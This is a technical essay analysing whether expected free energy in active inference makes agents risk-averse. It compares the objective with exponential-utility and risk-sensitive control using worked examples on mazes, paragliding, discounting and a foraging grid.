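$$\frac{1}{k+\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}_\mu\left[e^{(k+\theta)U}\right],$$

where U includes every reward and cost except the cost of steering. The ability to steer therefore has the same effect on value as a taste for risk. If θ = −k, the two cancel, and the value of a state is just the expected reward of letting the system drift. Dvijotham and Todorov obtained a discrete version by replacing the Kullback-Leibler cost with a Rényi divergence, a more general measure of the difference between distributions. They acknowledge that this departs from the usual risk-sensitive formulation, but it keeps the equations linear.

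Van den Broek and colleagues describe how these controllers can also delay a choice between targets. Suppose that an agent has to finish at either +1 or −1, both equally good, and that the noise again has a variance of 1 per unit of time. With more than one unit of time left, the agent steers towards the midpoint and waits to see which way the noise carries it, because committing early could mean spending effort to fight the noise later. With less time left, it heads for the nearer target once it has drifted off the midpoint. Such an agent gains nothing from unpredictability that doesn't save it effort, so a building full of randomly moving lifts would have no special appeal to it.

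### Why conditioning on success makes an agent optimistic

Many methods treat choosing an action as inference. The designer adds an imaginary event called success, whose probability given a history is proportional to exp(θU), with θ positive. The agent assumes success has occurred and uses Bayes' rule to work out which actions it probably took.

Bayes' rule produces the tilted distribution ν* over whole histories, so it changes the probabilities of the agent's actions, as intended, but also those of everything the environment does. If the agent succeeded, it was probably lucky, and that luck raises the action's probability under ν*.

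Suppose an agent can take either a sure reward of 1 or a ticket with a 10% chance of a reward of 5, and is initially equally likely to take either. With θ = 1, the sure reward has a weight of e = 2.72 and the ticket has a weight of 0.9 + 0.1e⁵ = 15.74. Given success, the agent concludes that it took the ticket with probability 0.85, even though the ticket's expected reward is half as large. It also concludes that, if it took the ticket, the ticket won with probability 0.94.

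The weight of each option is the exponential of θ times its certainty equivalent, so the agent is risk-seeking. Nass and colleagues similarly call relative entropy policy search "risk-seeking by construction". This method for training robots gives each trial a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

Letting the agent change its policy but not the transition probabilities fixes this. Bhole and colleagues show that the agent then maximises ordinary expected reward minus a cost for departing from its initial policy. In the example, the weights become e¹ = 2.72 for the sure reward and e⁰·⁵ = 1.65 for the ticket, so the agent takes the ticket with probability 0.38. If it repeats the calculation, each time starting from its latest policy, it ends up always taking the sure reward, whereas the agent that conditions on success ends up always taking the ticket.

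In a deterministic environment, both methods give the same policy because outcomes don't depend on luck, so the agent can't be optimistic about it. Expected free energy avoids this optimism in any environment because it scores the distribution that an action actually produces. Whether the entropy bonus makes the agent seek or avoid risk is a separate question.

### Independence

An agent with exponential utility ranks its options by E[exp(θU)]/θ. This is an average over histories, so it is linear in their probabilities, and the independence axiom holds. The certainty equivalent is not linear in the probabilities, but it gives the same ranking.

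At θ = −1, for instance, the agent values an even chance of 0 or 2 at 0.57, so it prefers a sure 0.6. If we replace each option with an even chance of that option or 10, the certainty equivalents become 1.29 for the option with the sure 0.6 and 1.26 for the other. The agent still prefers the first, as the axiom requires. An entropy bonus can reverse a preference in this kind of test.

Both objectives involve a Kullback-Leibler divergence, but only expected free energy breaks the axiom, because ν is chosen differently in each. With exponential utility, the imagined adversary or optimist picks the best ν for its purpose, and the expected reward and the divergence then combine into the logarithm of a single average. With expected free energy, ν is always Q, so the entropy of Q stays in the score. As a result, only the agent that minimises G would pay for a coin flip between two equally good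 states.

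## Whether expected free energy makes an agent risk-averse

Economists call an agent risk-averse if it would rather receive a gamble's average reward for certain than take the gamble. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues claim that minimising expected free energy makes an agent risk-averse, and they recommend such agents for work like robot-assisted surgery, where a mistake could be catastrophic. They argue that the divergence of Q from C grows when an action makes disfavoured outcomes likely, so an agent that minimises this divergence avoids those outcomes.

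Minimising "risk" in expected free energy is not obviously the same as being risk-averse. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) still uses "risk" for the divergence from a target distribution, C. An agent that minimises this divergence is trying to match C, which may itself be widely spread.

Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He uses the agent's prediction as its preferences, so expected free energy becomes the entropy of the predicted observations minus the information gain. From this he infers that the agent will favour actions with less variable outcomes. But information gain is itself the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity, so the two entropies cancel, leaving only the ambiguity. In a fully observed environment the ambiguity is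 zero for every action, so Gershman's agent would be indifferent between variable and predictable outcomes.

### Does the divergence keep an agent away from bad outcomes?

Da Costa and colleagues rely on a known property of the divergence D(Q‖C). If C has two peaks and Q can have only one, the Q that minimises the divergence is centred on one of those peaks rather than between them. Minimising the reversed divergence, D(C‖Q), would instead give a Q broad enough to cover both.

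This property is a comparison between two ways of fitting a distribution, so we can't infer from it how the agent will choose between a gamble and a sure thing. Suppose C gives three states the probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and the agent has two options. It can reach the first state for certain, with a divergence of ln(1/0.49) = 0.713, or it can reach each state with probability one third, with a divergence of 0.681. The agent takes the second option because its divergence is lower, accepting a one-in-three chance of the state it likes least when it could have reached one of its two favourites for certain.

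The divergence also doesn't penalise bad outcomes disproportionately. If C is proportional to exp(βR), a 10% chance of losing L units of reward lowers the expected log preference by 0.1βL, which is the weight a risk-neutral agent would give it. The entropy offsets that penalty and can outweigh it, which is why the earlier agent could prefer an action that might slip to one that always worked. A surgical robot with β = 1 would prefer a procedure with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that loses 10 units of reward to the same procedure without that risk. Strong preferences make this harmless in practice, but they make the robot risk-neutral about reward rather than risk-averse.

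Control theorists have found the same neutrality. Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026), in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, replace the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(Q\,\|\,C)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{Q(x)}{C(x)}\right)^{\alpha-1}.$$

They prove that minimising the Rényi divergence gives risk-averse control if α is above 1 and risk-seeking control if α is below 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the limit as α approaches 1, and Kataoka and colleagues call control based on it "inherently risk-neutral". *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) has the equivalent result for discrete time. Both papers use the divergence in the same direction as G does, so the direction alone can't make an agent risk-averse.

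These results hold only if the target distribution C already includes the system's own random drift, which then cancels. If C is built from rewards alone, the entropy term remains, and even α = 2 may not make the agent risk-averse. For example, with β = 1 and θ = −1, a gamble with an even chance of a reward of 0 or 2 has a certainty equivalent of 0.57. The Rényi divergence adds 0.69 for the gamble's randomness, so the agent values it at 1.26 and prefers it to a sure 1.

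### The maze with a thousand-dollar penalty

Da Costa and colleagues support their claim with a version of the T-maze in which each step spent in one upper arm pays $1,000 and each step in the other costs $1,000. The agent makes two moves and may leave either arm. It gets $1,000 for certain if it reads the cue and then collects the reward, whereas trying an arm first reveals where the reward is and leaves it with either $2,000 or nothing. They report that the active-inference agent reads the cue, because an upper arm might bring the penalty, while an agent that maximises expected reward plus information gain is indifferent between the two options.

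The agent that Da Costa and colleagues list as risk-averse should behave like the one they list as not risk-averse. The log preferences in the example are 1,000 for the reward, −1,000 for the penalty and zero elsewhere, up to a constant, so moving to an upper arm and moving to the cue both have an expected log preference of zero. Either move leaves 0.693 nats of entropy over the hidden state and has zero ambiguity, and after either one the agent knows where to go next. G is therefore the same for both moves. In its observation form, G is the negative of the sum of expected log preference and information gain, so the two agents are identical when log preferences equal reward.

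They point out that a reward maximiser will avoid the upper arms if we score the penalty as −1,001, but they dislike this remedy because nobody can say whether −1,001 or −1,005 is the right number. An active-inference agent needs the same remedy, however. If we write −1,001 into its log preferences, reading the cue becomes better by half a nat, and the modeller still has to choose the number.

### Three sources of an attitude to risk

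An agent that minimises G could get its attitude to risk from the curvature of its log preferences, the entropy bonus or the ambiguity term.

If we treat ln C(x) as the utility of an amount x, then, as in economics, an agent that maximised only the expected log preference would be risk-averse where ln C is concave (bends downwards), risk-seeking where it is convex and risk-neutral where it is straight. A Gaussian C gives a concave ln C, which is −x²/2 plus a constant if the mean is 0 and the variance 1. The Cauchy distribution, with C proportional to 1/(1 + x²), is also bell-shaped, but its logarithm is concave only within one unit of its peak. Suppose each agent can choose between being 10 units from the peak for certain and an even chance of being 5 or 15 units from it on the same side. The Gaussian agent takes the certain 10 and the Cauchy agent gambles. Both agents dislike being far from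 the peak, so disliking bad outcomes isn't enough to make an agent risk-averse.

The entropy bonus pulls towards spread whatever the curvature. Let the preferences be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that every available action leads to a Gaussian prediction with mean 0 and some variance v. The divergence is then

$$D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,C)=\tfrac12\left(v-1-\ln v\right).$$

| Variance of prediction | Expected log preference | Predictive entropy | Divergence |
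|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −1.04 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 1 | −1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.92 | 2.11 | 0.81 |

Under the expected log preference, the smallest variance ranks first. Any agent with a concave utility function would also rank it first, because the other predictions have the same mean and only add spread. Under the divergence, a variance of 1 ranks first because it matches the variance of the agent's preferences. The agent is averse to spread above that variance and attracted to it below. To raise the variance from 0.25 to 1, it would accept a mean as far as 0.80 from its favourite value. As the variance approaches zero, the divergence becomes infinite, so no prediction is worse for this agent than landing exactly on its favourite value every time.

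If we build the preferences from a reward of −x²/2, the preferred distribution has variance 1/β, so an agent with β = 100 wants a standard deviation of only 0.1. In the limit of large β, the agent behaves like an ordinary risk-averse agent with a quadratic utility, and its risk aversion comes entirely from the curvature of the reward.

The entropy bonus also depends on the odds, not the stakes. Suppose amounts come in discrete steps, and the agent starts at its favourite value and can take a fair bet that moves it x up or x down. The bet lowers the expected log preference by x²/2 and adds 0.693 nats of entropy, so the agent accepts bets of up to 1.18 and refuses larger ones. An expected-utility agent whose utility has the same curvature refuses all of these bets.

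The ambiguity term penalises noisy observations, whether the outcomes are good or bad. Economists instead use "ambiguity" to mean that the agent doesn't know the probabilities. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe the standard example, which Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. A player chooses between two boxes, each holding 100 black and white balls, and wins by drawing a black ball. The player knows that one box holds 50 of each colour but doesn't know the mix in the other. Most people bet on the known box, and they stay with it when white becomes the winning colour.

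An agent that minimises G over observations does the opposite and bets on the unknown box. Suppose it considers every mixture in that box equally likely. It then predicts black with probability 0.5 from either box, so the divergence terms are equal. If the hidden state is the mixture, the ambiguity is 0.693 nats for the known box but only 0.495 for the unknown one, which might be nearly all one colour. The agent prefers the unknown box because it expects to learn 0.198 nats about the contents from the draw, even though that information is useless once the bet is over.

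Da Costa and colleagues add that risk aversion is a hallmark of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose. But prospect theory only partly supports their point, since it also predicts that people will often gamble to avoid a loss.

### A paraglider and two mountains

Kuhn offers a test in which the entropy bonus does not affect the comparison. A paraglider stands between two mountains with a chasm between them. The path up the first mountain reaches a height of 1 km with probability 0.6, and the path up the second reaches 1.5 km with probability 0.4. The reward is the height reached, or zero if the paraglider ends up in the chasm. The table adds a third mountain that is not in Kuhn's example.

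| Mountain | Chance of success | Height (km) | Expected height | Expected √height | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.673 |
| Second | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.490 | 0.673 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.693 | 0.500 |

The first two mountains have the same expected reward and the same entropy, so the active-inference agent is indifferent between them at every β. Any agent with utility Rᶜ and c below 1, such as one whose utility is the square root of height, prefers the first mountain, which is safer. If expected free energy made agents risk-averse, the active-inference agent would prefer it too.

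The third mountain is safer still. The square-root agent ranks it highest, but the active-inference agent, whose log preferences equal height, ranks it lowest because its outcome is more predictable.

### Writing utility into the preferences

A defender of active inference can answer that log preferences need not be proportional to height. If we make C proportional to exp(β√R), the agent prefers the first mountain to the second. Kuhn doubts that this reply fits the philosophy behind active inference, which is an attempt to derive behaviour from physics and leaves little room for a utility function specific to each agent. That seems a weak objection to the mathematics, since modellers already give different agents different preference distributions. Gershman notes that utilities can always be written as log probabilities, and that planning with them is then a "notational variant" of Bayesian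 decision theory plus whatever the information term adds.

A defender who gives this reply can no longer claim that expected free energy makes the agent risk-averse. The agent avoids risk because someone gave it a concave utility function, which is the standard explanation of risk aversion in economics.

Active inference subsumes expected utility only as a limit, when preferences are strong enough to outweigh the entropy bonus. At any fixed β the bonus remains, and so do the violations of the independence axiom. With the square-root preferences and β = 1, the active-inference agent scores the three mountains at 1.27, 1.16 and 1.19 and picks the first, whereas the expected-utility agent picks the third. The two agree in this example only when β is above 1.86.

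Planning over several steps brings another restriction, because active-inference models usually multiply a preference for each step, so the log preferences add up. Suppose a fair coin toss decides between two outcomes in each of two gambles. The first gamble gives a reward of 1 at both of two steps or at neither, and the second gives a reward of 1 at either the first step or the second. Both gambles have a path entropy of 0.693 nats, and any utility that adds up over steps gives them the same expected value, however concave it is at each step. An agent with exponential utility and θ = −1 values the first gamble at 0.57 and the second at 1. To match that agent, C would have to be a distribution over whole histories that doesn't split into a product over steps.

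### From bounded rationality to expected free energy

Kuhn gets from expected utility to active inference by way of limited deliberation, building on a theory in Ortega and Braun's *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012). In this theory, an agent begins with habitual choice probabilities p₀, and thinking changes them to Q. Ortega and Braun require the cost of singling out an option to depend only on its probability p, to add up over stages and to be higher for less probable options. Only a cost of −(ln p)/β meets these conditions.

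A search gives the formula a concrete meaning. If an agent draws options at random and one in a thousand is acceptable, it needs a thousand draws on average. Ortega and colleagues show that the cost is proportional to the logarithm of that number, which here is 6.91/β. The agent then maximises

$$F[Q]=\sum_x Q(x)U(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_0).$$

By the variational formula, the maximizing Q is proportional to p₀ exp(βU), and the maximum value is the certainty equivalent of U under p₀ with θ = β.

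The meaning of β depends on what x is. If x is one of the agent's own actions, β measures the agent's resources. An agent with a very large β always finds the best action, and one with β near zero acts from habit. If the environment determines x, the agent can't change it by thinking, and Ortega and Braun interpret β as an attitude. A positive or negative β then works like a positive or negative θ. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) also obtain worst-case control by treating the environment as an opponent.

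Kuhn applies the formula to the outcomes of an action, with β positive and the transition probabilities P(s|a) in place of p₀. The best distribution for action a is

$$P^*(s|a)=\frac{P(s|a)\,e^{\beta U(s,a)}}{Z(a)},\qquad Z(a)=\sum_s P(s|a)\,e^{\beta U(s,a)}.$$

Kuhn then adopts P* as the agent's preference distribution, assumes that it is the same for every action, solves for U and substitutes the result back into F. Done carefully, the substitution gives

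$$F[Q]=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln Z(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}D_{KL}\left(Q(s|a)\,\|\,P^*(s|a)\right).$$

The quantity (ln Z(a))/β is the certainty equivalent of action a for a risk-seeking agent with θ = β. Kuhn drops ln Z(a) as irrelevant to the choice of action, although it generally differs between actions. If ln Z(a) is the same for every action, maximising F means minimising a divergence from preferences, as an active-inference agent does.

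The paraglider shows how much depends on this. With β = 1 and utility equal to height:

| Score | First mountain | Second mountain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| F with the best Q, which is ln Z(a) | 0.71 | 0.87 | Second |
| F with Q equal to the real odds | 0.60 | 0.60 | Indifferent |
| The same, with ln Z(a) dropped | −0.11 | −0.27 | First |

An agent that can imagine favourable odds is risk-seeking and takes the second mountain. If Q must equal the real odds, the information cost is zero and F is the expected utility. Dropping ln Z(a) then makes the agent look risk-averse, but only because this removes a risk-seeking term from a risk-neutral total.

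Z(a) can differ between actions even if P* is the same for all of them. Suppose the paraglider gets 1 extra unit of utility for choosing the second mountain, whatever happens on the way up. This bonus multiplies Z for that mountain by e^β but cancels out of P*, so the divergence is unchanged, and an agent that minimises the divergence would ignore the bonus. To derive expected free energy, Kuhn has to assume that both P* and Z are the same for all actions. Together, these assumptions produce the odds-dependent utilities described earlier.

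With finite utilities, the assumption about P* can't hold for the paraglider. P* gives zero probability to any state that the action cannot reach, so P* for each path excludes the other path's summit.

Kuhn acknowledges that in partially observed problems the derivation yields a different objective, expected free energy without the ambiguity term. A bounded agent with this objective would not avoid a sensor merely because it is noisy.

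## Discounting, horizons and termination

Economists and reinforcement-learning researchers usually discount the future, but most active-inference agents score a fixed number of steps and weight them equally. The usual justification, which Da Costa and colleagues also give, is that a sum over a fixed number of steps is finite without discounting.

A fixed horizon also suits the way these agents plan. An agent that scores whole action sequences has about a million to consider with four actions and ten steps, and it could not list them all for an unlimited future. Without discounting, G would also usually be infinite over such a future. For example, an agent that stayed forever in a state with a preference of 0.99 would add 0.01 nats to G at every step.

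The argument about convergence works if the last step is fixed, but an agent may instead look ten steps ahead, act once, and then look ten steps ahead again. Suppose such an agent, with β = 10, can either toss a coin at each step or enter a room that gives a reward of 1 on arrival, gives nothing afterwards and has no way out. Entering at once scores 1. Tossing the coin nine times and then entering scores 1 + 9 × 0.0693 = 1.62, because each toss earns an entropy bonus. The agent therefore tosses the coin, looks ten steps ahead again and finds the same plan best, so it never enters the room. If it discounted both reward and entropy by 0.9 per step, waiting one step would score only 0.069 + 0.9 = 0.969, and it would enter at once.

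Wei points out another convenience of discounting. Over an infinite discounted horizon, there is always an optimal policy that does not depend on the time step, whereas with a fixed last step the best action can depend on how many steps remain.

### Two places to put the discount factor

The simplest way to discount is to multiply the whole of G at each step by a power of γ. Under full observation, the agent then maximises

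$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(R_t+\frac{1}{\beta}H_t\right)\right],$$

where H_t is the entropy of the transition at step t. Reward and entropy shrink together, so a nat is worth 1/β units of reward at every step. The bound on lost reward over an infinite horizon assumed this form, and Wei uses the same kind of discounting to compare active inference with reinforcement learning.

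This sum is still a divergence between two distributions over paths if the path length is random. Suppose that the agent expects each step to be its last with probability 1 − γ, whatever it does, and that its preferences give every path length the same probability as its predictions do. The length probabilities then cancel, leaving the divergence at each step t multiplied by the probability γᵗ that the path reaches that step.

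The other option is to discount only the reward inside the preferences. Da Costa and colleagues put the total reward of a path in the exponent of C, so a modeller could simply put the discounted total there instead. The preference distribution at step t becomes proportional to exp(βγᵗR), and

$$G_t=\ln Z_t-\beta\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}[R]-H_t.$$

Only the reward is discounted, so the entropy keeps its full weight. The preference strength at step t is effectively βγᵗ instead of β, which makes the agent's preferences over outcomes in the distant future almost flat.

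The following example, which we derived ourselves, shows the consequence. Let β = 10 and γ = 0.9. At some future step the agent will get either a certain reward of 1 or a fair coin flip between two states, each with reward 0. The table compares the advantage of the sure reward with the advantage of the flip, both in nats.

| Step | Reward advantage of the sure state | Entropy of the flip, if all of G is discounted | Entropy of the flip, if only reward is discounted |
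|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 0.242 | 0.693 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 0.084 | 0.693 |
| 26 | 0.65 | 0.045 | 0.693 |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.010 | 0.693 |

If we discount all of G, the agent prefers the sure reward at every step. If we discount only the reward, it prefers the flip from step 26 onwards, even though both outcomes of the flip are worse than the sure reward. Stronger preferences only delay this switch, which comes at step 70 when β = 1,000.

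An agent that restarts its clock whenever it replans would change its mind before step 26, because the step would by then be close. But it may have to commit earlier. Suppose it must choose now between the sure reward at every step and the coin flip at every step. The discounted rewards total at most 100 nats over any horizon, while each flip adds 0.693 nats. Once the horizon reaches 145 steps, the agent therefore chooses to flip between poor states at every step. Over an infinite horizon the total entropy is infinite, so this kind of discounting doesn't make the sum converge, as it was meant to.

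### Risk aversion that fades with delay

Exponential utility of a discounted return has a similar problem with its parameter. Its certainty equivalent is

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\theta\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\right)\right].$$

A reward at step t is multiplied by θγᵗ in the exponent, so the agent's effective risk sensitivity at that step is θγᵗ rather than θ, measured in that step's units of reward. With θ = −1 and γ = 0.9, an even gamble between 0 and 2 is worth 0.57 now. At step 20 the effective θ is −0.12, and the same gamble is worth 0.94 in that step's units, close to its mean of 1.

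The best action can therefore change with time even when the state doesn't. If the agent chooses at every step between this gamble and a sure 0.8, it takes the sure reward at steps 0 to 8 and gambles from step 9 on.

The Bellman equation has to keep track of the changing θ. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, write it in a form equivalent to

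$$V(s,\theta)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\exp\left(\gamma\theta\,V(s',\gamma\theta)\right)\right].$$

The value on the right belongs to an agent with risk sensitivity γθ, which in turn depends on one with γ²θ, and so on.

Their main example is a lottery with a prize of 7, which the player can enter repeatedly. Before each run the player can pay 1 for an 80% chance of winning, enter free with a 50% chance, or accept 1 and enter with a 20% chance. Each run takes two steps, γ is 0.95 and θ is −1. The best policy is to accept the 1 for the first four runs and pay for the better odds after that, which has a certainty equivalent of 22.8. Always paying is worth 21.4, and the other two fixed choices are worth about 15.5 each.

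In this lottery, paying is best from the start for any θ between −0.67 and 0.43. The effective θ enters this range between the fourth run, where it is −0.74, and the fifth, where it is −0.66, which explains when the switch comes.

Bäuerle and colleagues prove that something similar always happens when there are finitely many states and actions. Some optimal policy changes for a limited number of steps and then stays the same forever, because θγᵗ eventually gets so close to zero that a single policy is best from then on. An earlier paper had stated this result, but Bäuerle and colleagues concluded that one of its inequalities was false and wrote a new proof. With infinitely many states, the best policy may keep changing forever.

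A risk-averse agent settles on a policy that a risk-neutral agent would also choose. If several policies tie for the highest expected return, the risk-averse agent takes the one with the least variance. Delay thus brings this agent closer to maximising expected reward. Delay has the opposite effect on an agent that discounts only the reward inside its preferences, because its effective β shrinks and the entropy comes to dominate.

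Because θ shrinks over time, the agent has to remember when it started. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) calls a decision problem time-consistent if a plan remains optimal when the agent solves the problem again later, and warns that this can fail when a risk measure applies to the whole discounted sum. For example, if the lottery player started afresh before every run, with θ back at −1, they would accept the 1 every time and never reach the point of paying for better odds. By the player's original standard, always accepting the 1 is worth 15.6 rather than 22.8.

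Two readings of γ that are equivalent for expected reward give different values under exponential utility. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9 as a discount factor, its return is certain to be 10, so it values the return at 10 for any θ. If we instead leave the rewards undiscounted and let each step be the last with probability 0.1, the expected total is still 10, but the total is now uncertain, and an agent with θ = −1 values it at 2.90.

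### Holding risk sensitivity fixed

Evan Porteus proposed a way to avoid the clock in 1975. The agent applies the same θ at every step:

$$V(s)=\max_a\left[R(s,a)+\frac{\gamma}{\theta}\ln\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\exp\left(\theta V(s')\right)\right].$$

Economists call these recursive risk-sensitive preferences. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, show that for a given process the recursion for the value has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The best action depends only on the state, and an agent that solves the problem again later has no reason to change its plan.

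However, the solution isn't an expected utility of the total return. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the agent receives 0 or 2 ten steps from now, and that θ = −1 and γ = 0.9. In units of reward at step ten, the prospect is worth 0.57 if the toss happens just before the payment but 0.81 if it happens during the first step. The discounted return has the same distribution either way, so any utility function of that return would give the two prospects the same value. Exponential utility of the discounted return, for instance, gives 0.83 for both.

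The recursion treats early and late tosses differently because it applies each certainty equivalent to the value one step ahead. After an early toss, the prize is still nine steps away, so discounting has already reduced that value. With smaller stakes, the agent is less averse to the gamble. It satisfies the independence axiom within a single step, but it also cares about when it will learn the result.

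This agent would give up reward for early news that it can't use. An agent that discounts all of G would too, if its state includes the result of the toss, because it would collect the entropy bonus sooner. With β = 10, the early toss is worth an extra 0.042 to it. That amount doesn't depend on the prize, whereas the recursive agent wouldn't care about the timing if both prizes were equal. A risk-seeking agent with recursive preferences would rather wait for the news.

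Sargent and Stachurski give another reason to abandon discounted expected utility. In their example, a job pays either $10,000 or $1 a day, and the worker chooses whether one coin toss on the first day sets the wage for life or a new toss sets it each day. An agent whose utility is a sum over days must be indifferent between the two, but most people would not be.

For a smaller version, let the pay be 0 or 2 per step, with θ = −1 and γ = 0.9:

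| Objective | One toss for life | A new toss every step |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discounted return | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential utility of the discounted return | 0.69 | 7.57 |
| Recursive risk-sensitive preferences | 0.69 | 5.66 |

Both risk-sensitive agents prefer the daily toss. The recursive agent values it less because it remains as cautious about distant tosses as about the next one.

*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work by Thoppe and others showing that the two versions can rank policies differently. If rewards are never negative and every policy eventually ends the episode, the two optimal values differ by at most K(1 − γ), where K is an upper limit on the expected length of an episode. Both values are averages of exponentials that lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than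 1 anyway, and the bound is informative only if K is below 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

Naskar and colleagues tested the recursive version on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns with a cliff along the bottom. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and a fall carries a penalty of 30. Moves fail with probability 0.02 in the row beside the cliff, 0.8 in the next row and never in the top row. A risk-neutral learner and one with θ = −0.0001 both took the short route beside the cliff. With θ = −10, the learned routes stayed further from the cliff. Entropy would pull an agent minimising G towards the row where moves fail with probability 0.8, because its entropy bonus would be largest there.

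### When actions decide how long the episode lasts

The cliff problem ends when the agent reaches the goal, so a reward of −1 per step gives the agent a reason to get there quickly. If we added 2 to every step's reward, each step would give a reward of 1, and an agent that got no extra reward for reaching the goal would do best never to reach it. The agent's choices can change because adding a constant to each step's reward changes the total by an amount that depends on the length of the episode. Adding the same constant to the utility of every whole history would leave its choices unchanged.

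In expected free energy, the constant is ln Z, which comes from making the preferences sum to one. Over a fixed number of steps, it adds the same total to every plan. If an action can end the episode, longer plans add ln Z more times.

Suppose there are ten states, one with reward 1 and nine with reward 0, and that β = 1. The preference for the best state is 0.232. An agent that stays there adds −ln 0.232 = 1.46 nats to G at every step, or 14.6 in total with γ = 0.9. If the agent could leave the problem and we counted nothing after its departure, it would leave. If we dropped ln Z, each step in the best state would contribute −1, and the agent would stay.

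Raising the rewards cannot solve this, because divergence and ambiguity are never negative. With normalised preferences, no future can therefore score better than an ending with zero expected free energy. The constant also depends on how finely the modeller describes the world. If we split each of the nine poor states into ten, the penalty for a step in the best state rises from 1.46 to 3.53 nats, although nothing about that state has changed.

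The remedy is to treat the end as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, and to keep counting. All futures then have the same length and ln Z cancels again. If s⁺ is the end state, the agent pays −ln C(s⁺) at every later step, so the terminal cost is

$$G^+=\frac{-\ln C(s^+)}{1-\gamma}.$$

### A grid on which the agent can starve

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote derive this formula for an agent that must eat to survive, but they don't use the value it gives. Their agent lives on the five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It has at most 30 units of energy and loses one at each step. If it lands on a source that holds food, it gains 15. At zero it dies and can no longer move. Food that is present remains with probability 0.8 at each step, and an empty source refills with probability 0.2. The agent can tell whether a source holds food only when standing on it. Elsewhere,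 its signal about that source is equally likely to indicate food or no food, whether or not food is there.

They also ran a version in which a visit can use up the food, and report similar behaviour. But they list the chance that food survives a step as 0.8 whether or not there is a visit. With those values the two versions are identical, so the second adds no evidence that the result is robust.

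Let s be the agent's location and energy, which it sees, h the state of the food, which it doesn't, and b its belief about the food. Their discounted recursion is

$$G(s,b,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(s'|s,b,a)-\ln C(s')-\ln P(o'|s',h')\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[G(s',b')\right],$$

$$G(s,b)=\sum_a\pi(a|s,b)\,G(s,b,a),\qquad \pi(a|s,b)\propto\exp\left(-d\,G(s,b,a)\right).$$

The inverse temperature d sets how consistently the agent picks the action with the lowest G. At d = 0 it acts at random, and in the limit of infinite d it always picks that action. The discount factor is 0.99.

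This form is more practical than the tree search in *Sophisticated Inference*, where computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote store scores for beliefs rounded to the nearest tenth, interpolate between them, and update the whole table until it stops changing. Computation in their method grows only linearly with the number of steps, and the agent can look up its actions afterwards without replanning.

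They say that discounting guarantees a single solution, which is true if the agent always takes the best action. The guarantee fails for finite d because small changes in the scores also change the policy. If two actions have scores that differ by 2.4/d, moving each score by a small amount ε in opposite directions can change their policy-weighted average by 1.2ε, and a discount of 0.99 is too weak to offset this. Their calculations did converge, after 300 to 400 rounds.

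The agent's preferences are the same for all living states, and its preference for a dead state is one in a million. The formula gives a terminal cost of 13.8/0.01, or about 1,382 nats. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried this value and two others:

| Terminal cost | Implied preference for death | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At d up to about 2.5, the agent scores being nearly dead as better than being full |
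| 100 | 0.37 | It avoids death and acts more randomly when well fed |
| 1,382 | 0.000001 | It survives far longer, but covers much less of the grid and acts almost deterministically when its energy is low |

When d is large, the terminal cost makes little difference.

The preferences in the middle column make sense only relative to a value of 1 for every living state. If the preferences summed to one, each of the 750 living combinations of location and energy would have a preference of at most 1/750. Each step of life would then carry a penalty of 6.6 nats before any entropy bonus, and an unlimited life would carry a penalty of about 660. The agent would therefore prefer death, whose penalty is only 100. Since their agent avoids death at that penalty, they must have left out the normalising constant.

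The leftover constants may also explain why the agent starves itself when the terminal cost of death is zero. Away from the food, a living agent incurs at least 0.693 nats of ambiguity per step, for a discounted total of at least 69 nats over an unlimited future. Death ends this accumulation because the terminal cost formula has no ambiguity term. An agent with a large d can avoid the ambiguity by staying on a food source, but an agent that acts more randomly expects to keep wandering off.

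### Survival, exploration and the price of death

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote used a terminal cost of 100 for the rest of their experiments. They then varied d from 0.5 to 10.

At d = 0.5, the agent survived for 539 steps on average. For d up to 1, it typically covered 22 or 23 of the 25 squares and visited both sources in 80 to 85% of its lives. At d = 2.5, it visited the second source in only 5% of its lives. At d = 10, it survived for 4,883 steps, but it spent 99.8% of them on one source and typically covered six squares. In their reading, the active-inference agent survives longer by giving up exploration.

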